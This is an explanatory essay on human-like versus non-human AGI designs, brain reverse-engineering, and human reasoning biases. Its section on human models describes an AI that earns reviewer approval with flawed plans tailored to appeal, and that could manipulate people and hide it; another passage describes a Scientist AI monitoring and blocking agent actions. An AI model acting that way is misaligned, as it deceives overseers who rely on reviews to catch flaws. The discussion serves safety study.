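But the theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs. It does not rule out a proof about one particular program, and Yudkowsky uses the same theorem to make the opposite point. Engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they understand. So the theorem alone can't show that every AGI is impossible to verify.

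The practical obstacles are more persuasive, and Yampolskiy and Fox list several of them, even though they count against what the two hope for. Errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, and a single bug would void the guarantee. A hardware fault after the design was finished might also void it. A machine that improves itself must also reason about itself, and Löb's theorem limits that reasoning. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine deciding whether to hand over to a successor that reasons by the same rules would therefore have to trust those rules without being able to prove them sound.

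Engineers would also need to know what to prove, and "does not harm people" has no exact definition the way multiplication does. Even a flawless proof that a machine obeys its instructions would be of little use if the instructions contained a loophole, such as letting the machine redefine a second as a millennium.

Jilk, Herd and colleagues are probably right that no one can offer a complete proof for any AGI that people can now foresee, but some designs may be easier to check than others. People can sometimes verify part of a system, or arrange its work so that less depends on its good intentions. Yampolskiy and Fox describe a scientist who limits what he needs to trust an AI with, without verifying the AI at all. He has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and he asks a confined AI which to try first. Because he devised both cures himself,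 neither can be a trick by the AI, and the worst a false answer can do is delay him by three years.

The argument about verification also gives no positive reason to trust a human-like machine. Its supporters would rely on knowledge of human behaviour instead of a proof, but that knowledge applies only to the extent that the machine resembles people.

### AI that is not an agent

The scientist with two cures needs an answer and has no use for a machine with its own plans. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, bases its account of advanced AI on this idea. Drexler says that people who study superintelligence usually imagine a mind inside a rational agent, an image taken from an idealised model of human decision-makers. If he is right, even the supposedly alien minds in discussions of AI risk are modelled on humans.

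Drexler proposes thinking about services instead. Suppose a government wants a transit system for a new city. One AI service forecasts where people will travel, another proposes routes, another estimates costs, and another looks for ways each route could fail. Officials choose among the results. Each service completes its task and stops, and none has any aim for the city. Drexler calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services". It would count as general intelligence because it would include the service of developing new services when no existing one could do a job.

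Drexler's approach would change the problem of self-improvement. Yudkowsky worries about one agent that rewrites itself, whose goals have to survive every rewrite. Drexler instead pictures research tools improving other tools across many separate systems, with people able to test or reject each new product, so no single set of goals has to last through thousands of generations. He expects that agents able to rewrite themselves will become easier to build but less useful, because people will already have very capable services by then. He allows that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence, but denies that human-like skills must come with human-like goals.

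Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues went further in 2025 and proposed a system they call Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might account for the observations and give each a probability. Another part would use those theories to answer questions.

Suppose the officials ask how likely a planned tunnel under the river is to flood within thirty years. The system has two theories about the river. One has a 70 per cent probability and implies a 2 per cent chance of flooding, and the other has a 30 per cent probability and implies a 20 per cent chance. The answer is the weighted average, 0.7 × 2 plus 0.3 × 20, or 7.4 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and a real system would use far more theories.) Developers would train the system to match its probabilities to the evidence, and would not reward it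 for anything that happened after someone read the answer. The system's score would be the same if the officials abandoned the tunnel, so its training would give it no reason to influence their decision.

Such a system would also try to explain why people say what they do. If a contractor's brochure called the tunnel watertight, the system would allow for the contractor being mistaken or lying, whereas a model that imitates text might repeat the claim. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to guard against less trustworthy AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

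The main difficulty with both proposals is that people want agents. An official who has a good transit plan will soon want a machine to carry it out, and a company whose rivals let their AI act at once may be unwilling to have staff approve every step. Turning an answering system into an agent also takes little work. A programmer could write a loop that asks the system which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The combined system would pursue that goal even though the answering system still had none of its own.

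Drexler thinks that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that AGI agents offer no compelling value over services. Yet AI companies have put great effort into general-purpose models that choose their own steps through long tasks. He could rightly reply that his picture allows for agents as one kind of service, but the more tasks a single agent takes on, the closer his picture comes to the one he wanted to replace. He also accepts that services could strengthen people who mean harm, and could be used to build dangerous agents and seductive or addictive products. He calls for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

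### A machine that knows its examiners

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of officials who must decide whether an AI's transit plan is any good. They argue that the officials should trust the plan less if the AI understands people. A "human model" is their term for the part of a system that represents what people want or approve of, or that imitates human thought and behaviour in some other way.

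Proponents distinguish what people want from what looks good to them when they have limited time and information. Suppose a machine is asked to design a transit plan, which people can only test by looking at it. If the machine knows about transit but nothing about its examiners, it can pass mainly by producing a good plan. Once it also knows about its examiners, it can pass by producing a plan that appeals to them, and the test can't distinguish that plan from a good one.

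An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two machines are equally good at transit, and each produces 100 plans, 60 of them good. Reviewers approve 90% of the good plans from each machine. They also approve 20% of the bad plans from the machine that knows only transit, and 80% of the bad plans from the machine that also knows what reviewers like.

| | Knows only transit | Also knows the reviewers |
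|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Bad plans approved | 8 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Share of approved plans that are good | 87% | 63% |

Before the review, a plan from either machine had a 60 per cent chance of being good. Approval raises that to 87 per cent for the first machine and barely changes it for the second. Training that rewarded approval is enough to cause this, even if the second machine doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, and whose high score is better evidence of skill at passing exams than of knowledge of the subject.

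Some of the problem would remain even without the human model. If engineers reject a bad plan, adjust the machine and try again, they may eventually arrive at a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this process creates much weaker pressure toward hidden flaws than a human model does, because a machine that models people can tailor its plans to them far more often than engineers can rebuild it.

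They also expect models of humans to make the worst failures worse. Suppose a programmer reverses a plus and a minus sign, so that the machine minimises what it should maximise. A machine meant to solve abstract puzzles will be very bad at puzzles, but one whose objective is an accurate model of human preferences will work towards what people least want. A machine that understands people can also more easily manipulate them and hide what it is doing. And if a machine truly cares about human values, a hostile outsider could threaten the things it cares about.

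This argument applies to some human-like designs more than others, because it concerns what a machine knows as well as how it works. An LLM doesn't have a human-like architecture, but it has learned a great deal in training about people and what they approve of. A brain-like AGI that grew up in an artificial world without people might know very little about them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest computer-generated worlds as a safer training ground than human text and video. But the supporters of brain-like AGI who want to make it safe through upbringing would surround it with people. A brain-like AGI might also have a good model of humans from the start, namely itself. Yudkowsky observes that people predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because the two are alike. A machine sufficiently like us could do the same.

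The best reply is that human models are extremely useful, as Kumar and Garrabrant themselves argue. A transit system is for people, so the task of designing one is hard even to describe without mentioning them. Instructions that don't mention people tend to omit things people care about. And even if someone built a superintelligent theorem prover that had no information about humanity, it is not obvious how anyone would use it to make the future better. Drexler wants strong models of human approval and disapproval to guide his proposed AI services, so his alternative to a human-like mind includes the component that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

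They don't consider their arguments decisive. They ask for more research on safety without human models, and they conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all. The second option is hardly available any more for general-purpose AI that learns from human writing, but it may still be available for narrower systems, such as those that design materials or prove theorems. Their conclusion also counts against a careless partial copy of the human mind, which would know a good deal about people without reliably caring about them.

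### A worker that could suffer

Kumar and Garrabrant also mention a moral problem. A system that predicted people in enough detail might contain something that could feel pleasure and pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such a being "mind crime". If a machine's model of a person could have feelings, a machine that works like a person throughout seems even more likely to have them. Shanahan presents the human-like route as an alternative, then asks whether people really want to create something capable of suffering as well as empathy.

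Dietrich and colleagues go through the reasons people have had for wanting to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and think none of them justifies building one that also has a human psychology. Some people want the challenge, but unlike a mountaineer, who risks her own life, an AI researcher would impose the risk on the machine. Dietrich and colleagues compare this to having a baby out of boredom. Others want humanity to have an equal in the universe, but that does nothing for the machine, which could end up as an exhibit or a pet. Scientists hope to learn how human intelligence works, but they would already need to know much of that to build the machine. The economic reason is to have machines do work that is too dangerous, expensive or unpleasant for people. Dietrich and colleagues say that making a worker with a human-like mind for this purpose is building a slave.

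Dietrich and colleagues argue that a human-like intelligence would suffer. They say that even bacteria register stress, and that a human-like intelligence would also imagine future events and register stress about those, which they hold constitutes suffering. The last step is doubtful, because a spreadsheet can forecast a loss without dreading it. They need some further reason to think that a machine's stress would feel like anything. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom they name as an opponent, assumes that AIs will not be conscious. Dietrich and colleagues assume neither that AIs must be conscious nor that they can't be, and treat the possibility as a moral hazard. That seems wiser while nobody knows what consciousness depends on, since one mistaken design could run in many copies.

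But the same uncertainty weakens the case for unhuman designs. If nobody knows which features produce feeling, nobody can be sure that an unfamiliar mind lacks them. Such a mind might also suffer without showing it in a way people would recognise. Likeness to humans is still a reason for concern, because humans are the clearest example of beings that suffer.

Yampolskiy and Fox would prevent the problem by leaving out whatever gives humans their moral status. Their machines would be tools that feel no pain and don't desire freedom or social standing. They also have a political reason for this design, because they think that arbitrarily extending human rights to machines, which are easily copied, would break a political system that exists partly to help people get along. They want expert boards to review AGI research, as ethics boards review medical experiments.

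This solution conflicts with the proposal to make AGI safe through social drives. A machine that needs company can be lonely, and one that cares about others can grieve for them. If Jilk, Herd and colleagues are right that such drives support both good behaviour and intelligence, engineers who removed them to prevent suffering might also make the machine less safe or less capable. Nobody knows whether a drive could guide behaviour in the right way without the machine feeling anything.

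Dietrich and colleagues also reject the ideal of AI as a tool, and would prefer a colleague. They object that aligning AI with human values makes it subservient to human wishes, though this matters only if the AI has interests of its own. People rarely think alone, they point out, since even a shopper relies on a written list, and most difficult problems take several people. The AI partner they describe would recognise when it could not solve a problem, know whom to ask for help, and want to be a good member of the team. It would need a theory of how its human colleagues think, including where they tend to fail. A machine that is not supposed to replicate people would therefore have to know a lot about human psychology, and Kumar and Garrabrant would have good reason to worry about how much it knew about human weaknesses.

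## Whether human cognition would be easy or hard to copy

The arguments for and against a human-like machine matter in practice only if someone can build one. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two analogies that lead to opposite conclusions about how hard that would be. One, from Yudkowsky, is that building an aeroplane is easier than enlarging a bird. The other is that someone who knows nothing about architecture would find it easier to replicate an existing house than to design a new one that won't collapse.

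The bird analogy assumes that the builder has to change the original and keep it alive throughout. It also assumes that intelligence, like flight, depends on principles that people can discover and apply in other materials. The house analogy needs neither assumption, because the copier only wants another house of the same kind. But it assumes that she can see everything that matters. If she never noticed the original's foundations, her replica will crack and she won't know why.

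Sotala and Yampolskiy use both analogies to discuss whole brain emulation. The house analogy applies to making the first copy, and the bird analogy applies to attempts to improve it. An emulation's makers could try changes on spare copies and restore any that went wrong, but they might still find few changes that helped much. They would also have to reproduce low-level detail, while designers of other kinds of AGI can choose principles that run efficiently on existing machines.

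Builders of brain-like AGI would study the brain to learn some of its design principles and then build something different, so neither analogy fits well. The difficulty would depend largely on how many principles they had to learn.

### The part of the brain that learns

Byrnes thinks building a brain-like AGI would be far easier than understanding the brain. He bases this on his proposal, defended in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026), that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". A part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. Memory is the simplest example, since the ability to recall things is useless until there is something to recall.

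On his account, the learning parts are the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up another 10 per cent. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth. He calls these the steering subsystem because they contain the innate drives that shape what the rest of the brain learns.

This doesn't make the newborn brain a blank slate, because its learning parts come with rules for changing their connections, rules for producing signals, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Learned behaviour can also be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognise a good song but not knowing how to sing one. It experiments until it produces a song it approves of, so every bird of the species ends up singing much the same song.

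If Byrnes is right, engineers could ignore most of what makes a brain look complicated. Much of an adult brain's complexity would be learned content, which a machine could acquire for itself. An artificial network that recognises images contains a huge variety of feature detectors that nobody designed. They come from a fairly simple procedure that repeatedly adjusts each connection slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Engineers could also leave some parts out, since people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum, and infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. Where the details do matter, engineers could look them up in existing research. For example, a 2016 study distinguishes 180 areas in the human cortex.

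Byrnes also points out that humans invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors had to deal with. He can imagine how a learner that relied on very general regularities, such as that things are often made of other things, might eventually get there, but not how a vast collection of special-purpose mechanisms would. This is a good reason to think that the brain contains some powerful general learner, but it doesn't help us estimate how long it will take to find out how that learner works. Byrnes says it could take five years, twenty or a hundred.

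Some critics object that intelligence needs a body. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes answers with the example of the author Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who wrote acclaimed books despite lifelong quadriplegia. If some aspect of having a body does matter, Byrnes expects engineers could supply it with a virtual body, simulated hormones or a robot. That seems plausible for competence, but it gives less reason to expect that the machine will also acquire human sympathies, since copying the steering subsystem's social drives is a separate and perhaps harder job.

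### Does the cortex start out empty?

The main rival to Byrnes's view is evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. They hold that the mind consists largely of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. If intelligence is mostly a large collection of such programs and shortcuts, copying it would mean copying a great many separate parts.

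In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell collects evidence against this view. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells in that region came to respond to the features that visual cortex normally detects, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in the part of the cortex that normally handles vision.

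One argument for innate specialisation is that nearly every human brain does the same jobs in the same places, and much of this layout is shared with other species. A critic in the discussion of Cannell's post suggested that any general learning system might be an inefficient fallback for when the specialised modules fail. Cannell replied that the rewiring evidence was decisive, at least for the cortex. That is too strong, because the rewired ferrets' poorer sight could mean that auditory cortex has some innate fitness for sound, although it could also be a result of crude surgery. The consistent layout is also weak evidence, because the nerves from the eyes arrive at the same place in everyone, so a region that learned from whatever input it received would learn to see in everyone.

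A calf can walk within an hour or so of birth, which looks like a problem for Byrnes, but he would attribute such abilities to the brainstem, which has its own circuits for sight and movement. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. Evidence from human infants is harder to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Researchers often test infants at three months, by which time they have already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

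Another piece of evidence comes from granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Byrnes thinks granule cells connect to nearby signals largely at random. If so, the meaning of each combination isn't fixed in advance, and evolution could not have built knowledge of it into the cells that receive it. He acknowledges that the randomness is partly an inference. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring, but he is less sure about vertebrates.

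The neuroscientist Tony Zador puts much more weight on what animals are born with. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory quotes him as saying that the human ability to learn language depends heavily on circuits that are "primed and ready". Comparisons between species have not settled this. Parrots learn words and cats don't, which could be because parrots have special circuits or because they have more neurons. Cats have larger brains, but neurons in bird brains are packed so densely that a large parrot has more of them in its equivalent of the cortex than a cat has. However, a chimpanzee has several billion cortical neurons and can't talk, which suggests that having many neurons isn't enough.

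Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, describes how both sides could be partly right. Its author has suggested since 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, signals that measure how badly a brain region is performing, and that these train different parts of the cortex. A baby might then be born with no knowledge of faces but with a signal that rewards attention to them. Its cortex would learn everything it knew about faces, but evolution would still have caused it to learn about them early and well.

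The cortex could learn from scratch and still be difficult to copy. Byrnes says his learning-from-scratch hypothesis would hold even if the cortex ran 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. But he thinks every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm with different settings, and he doubts that a general learning algorithm could be very complicated. The argument that copying the cortex is manageable depends mostly on these two claims, and neuroscientists disagree about them.

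### What fits in 750 megabytes

The size of the human genome limits how much information a newborn brain can contain before it learns anything. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds.

A full wiring diagram of the human cortex would be far too big to fit in the human genome. If the cortex has 10 billion neurons, picking out one of them takes about 33 bits. If each neuron sends signals to 3,000 others, a list of all the connections would need 10 billion × 3,000 × 33 bits, or roughly 10¹⁵. That is more than 160,000 times the capacity of the genome. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302 × 302, or 91,204 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The worm's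 genome therefore has room to specify its wiring in full, while human wiring has to depend on general rules of growth, on chance and on learning.

Whatever makes humans intelligent need not be simple, though people sometimes conclude that it must be. The human genome holds 750 megabytes, which is nearly 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Most of it has nothing to do with the special design of the brain, since it also has to build livers and run cells, and some of it may do nothing. But if only 1 per cent concerned that design, that would still be nearly 190,000 lines of undocumented code.

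The limit is also compatible with innate modules. It rules out specifying the cortex one connection at a time, but a short rule can produce a large, specialised structure. Cannell notes that the main visual area has about 200 million neurons and may need no more genetic code than a much smaller region. Evolved modules could likewise need little genetic code.

A short description can also be very hard to find. A password of twenty random characters fits on a sticky note but is practically impossible to guess. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the human genome, and engineers who know the approximate length of the description must still work out its contents. A gene lists a protein's parts in order, and physics then folds the protein into a working shape. Anyone trying to derive the brain's algorithm from the genome would have to work out that step and all the later ones,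 which evolution never had to do. The genome's limited size is still good evidence that the brain's trillions of connections were not each set innately, but it can't be used to estimate how long reverse-engineering will take.

### A chip, a worm and a fly

Even with perfect data, researchers may not be able to understand how a system works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the roughly 3,500 transistors of the 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

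One of Jonas and Kording's methods was to disable the chip's transistors one at a time. They found some whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong from running. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in an addition, and have no special connection with the game, but a neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that they did. With the other methods, Jonas and Kording also found patterns in the data but not how the chip was organised, which its engineers had fully understood.

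Byrnes could fairly reply that the 6502 doesn't learn. Someone building a brain-like AGI needs to find the learning rule, and the machine can then learn the equivalent of Donkey Kong itself. The experiment is a stronger objection to trying to understand an adult brain by examining its parts. Still, a learning rule is also an algorithm, and brain researchers have much worse access to neurons than Jonas and Kording had to transistors.

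Whole brain emulation is supposed to avoid the need for this kind of understanding, but research on the roundworm shows how much a copy based on wiring alone can miss. Researchers published a nearly complete map of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet used it to build a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether it excites or inhibits it. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what they had expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch, and the map doesn't include those signals.

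Work on fruit flies has been more encouraging. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map for the simulation that reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. They gave every neuron the same crude rule of adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold, and they estimated from each neuron's chemistry whether it excited or quieted its neighbours. It is striking that such a simple model worked at all. But it doesn't learn, it leaves out the drifting chemicals, and it has reproduced only a few of the things a fly does.

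| Brain | Neurons | Wiring that researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Nearly all of it, in 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | The whole brain, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Pieces, including about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | Fragments, including about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in 2024 |

The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's, and its map came 38 years after the worm's. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, which amounts to a little more than two further 460-fold increases. At that pace, the first complete human map would arrive after 2100. This estimate is crude and probably too pessimistic, because software now does most of the tracing that people used to do by hand. But an emulation that kept a person's character would need more than a map.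 It would also need the strength of each connection and the rules by which it changes. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone will emulate a human brain before AGI is developed another way, unless progress on the other approaches stalls for decades.

### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Engineers could also try to copy human cognition without modelling the brain, by training a system on examples of what people do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that this can't work. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who fails even under unrealistically good working conditions.

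Their theorem concerns a learning problem with two inputs. Ingenia gets a source of examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and a maximum length for the program she has to find. The program succeeds if it chooses a suitable behaviour slightly more often than blind chance would. In symbols, if *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set that would be human-like in situation *s*, the program *A* must satisfy

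Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the size of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

This is a very low standard. Suppose a person might plausibly give 50 of 1,000 possible replies to a remark. A random choice then succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the program must beat chance by 1/*n*², it has to succeed 5.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method may even fail to find such a program on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding one doesn't shrink too fast either. According to the theorem, the problem is still intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a feasible amount of time as situations grow longer. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable too.

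The proof links Ingenia's problem to one that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of symbols labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could apply it to the stream and test the program it produced. A program that did noticeably better than chance would show that the labels had a pattern, and repeated failure would show that they didn't. Since nobody can solve that problem efficiently, she can't have such a method.

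Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this argument. The stream of labelled strings could come from almost any process, so the proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn almost any pattern. But she wanted it to learn only human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for example, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A method could use that structure to learn human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary strings.

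Guerzhoy shows how serious the gap is by applying the proof to a different task. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" changes nothing in the mathematics, but the proof then implies that machines can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, even though they learned to do so years ago. The same reasoning implies that a machine can't learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

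Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and her colleagues treat it as significant that the proof allows only processes from which a computer can generate examples quickly. But he answers that this still admits patterns that look nothing like human conduct, including the output of codes designed to be unpredictable. A defender could also argue that human conduct includes such patterns, because a person can follow any procedure, even one that encrypts a message. No machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but few people want AGI for that. In many other cases people work with pen and paper, so the examples could include the intermediate steps and be easier to learn from.

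Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The theorem establishes that no efficient method can learn every pattern a short program could produce, which computer scientists had known in substance since the 1980s. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks a better proof would need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for learning systems whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human data. Even a successful proof would apply most directly to machines that learn by imitating people, and much less to an emulation, which copies a brain without having to infer anything from the person's behaviour.

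### What language models have already shown

LLMs are the best practical test so far of whether engineers need to copy the brain. Their developers did not try to reproduce the organisation of the human mind, yet in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Solving very hard mathematics problems therefore doesn't require a human-like architecture, though such an architecture might be useful for other things.

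Cannell would describe the same facts as engineers arriving at the brain's design in a different way. He argued in 2015 that simple networks plus general learning were perhaps the only workable path to AGI. He reasoned that if the brain already gets nearly as much computation from its energy as physics allows, and its learning methods are fairly simple, then competitors have little room to do better and will end up doing something similar. *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post from the company Cannell founded, treats the success of large trained models as confirmation.

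General learning at a large scale worked much better than many believers in innate modules expected, which confirms part of his view. But machines don't have to meet the brain's limits on size and energy. A data centre can use as much power as a town to run a design that would be impractical in a skull. An LLM also has no hypothalamus, and its connections usually stop changing when its developers release it. If such a system counts as brain-like, engineers may well converge on brain-like designs, but that wouldn't show whether the result will have anything like human motives.

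Byrnes doesn't think LLMs will reach AGI. His example of AGI is a machine that, with no human help, writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. In early 2026 he wrote that LLMs fell comically short of this, because people had to keep assigning them tasks and putting larger projects back on track. He also observes that humans invented language from nothing, which LLMs can't do without language in their training data.

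He attributes the gap to LLMs getting their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation learning, which turns examples of human text directly into behaviour. He thinks this makes them comparatively likely to follow instructions in a common-sense way, but also keeps them from figuring out things far beyond what people have already done. A brain-like AGI would learn from the consequences of its own actions, so it would have neither that limit nor the accompanying safety benefit.

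Evidence from real businesses partly supports him. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models did much better and mostly made a profit, though staff still had to step in. Running a shop is much simpler than building a billion-dollar company, but the improvement took only months, and developers have released stronger models since. Developers also now make extensive use of reinforcement learning to train models, including the one Google DeepMind entered in the Olympiad, so imitation explains less of what the newest systems can do.

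Byrnes's example is still a fair test, because no LLM is known to have passed it, but it can't show that only a brain-like design would pass. If LLMs or their successors pass, engineers won't need to copy the brain to make AI competent, and anyone who still wants to copy it will have to justify the delay on grounds of safety. If LLMs and their successors fail, companies will have a strong commercial reason to build brain-like AGI, whether or not anyone knows how to make it kind. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily come sooner or later.

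## What research on human reasoning errors shows

Engineers who copied human cognition might also copy its errors. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began studying these errors in the early 1970s by giving people short problems and checking their answers against logic or probability theory. They concluded that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. The same shortcuts produce cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgement from a standard such as logic or probability theory. A bias pushes most people in the same direction, so it doesn't tend to cancel out over many judgements as random errors do.

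### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller.

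Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 of 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

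The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students who saw this version, 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The researchers also asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56 per cent picked the feminist bank teller, which could not be the better bet.

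Training in statistics helped when the comparison was easy to see. When people rated how likely each statement was, 82 per cent of untrained undergraduates made the mistake, compared with 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science also made it. Doctors made the same mistake about medical cases. Tversky and Kahneman described patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked hospital physicians to rank how likely various symptoms were. On average, 91 per cent ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

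### A wheel of fortune and an outbreak

In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce this effect, which psychologists call anchoring.

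An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted their estimates upwards, but by far too little.

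The disease problem tests whether people's choices depend on how the options are worded. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. They told 152 students that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while another had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. One programme would result in 400 deaths, while the other had a one-in-three chance of no deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600. Of this group, only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

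Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so only the wording had changed. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people think of outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer to gamble.

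### One positive test

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. In the 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in which people read short descriptions of individuals supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. One group was told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. One description said that Dick was 30, married, capable and popular with his colleagues. This suggested neither profession, so the first group should have put the chance that he was an engineer at 70 per cent and the second at 30 per cent, but both said 50 per cent. Participants gave the correct figures when they had no description, so they understood base rates but ignored them when given a description.

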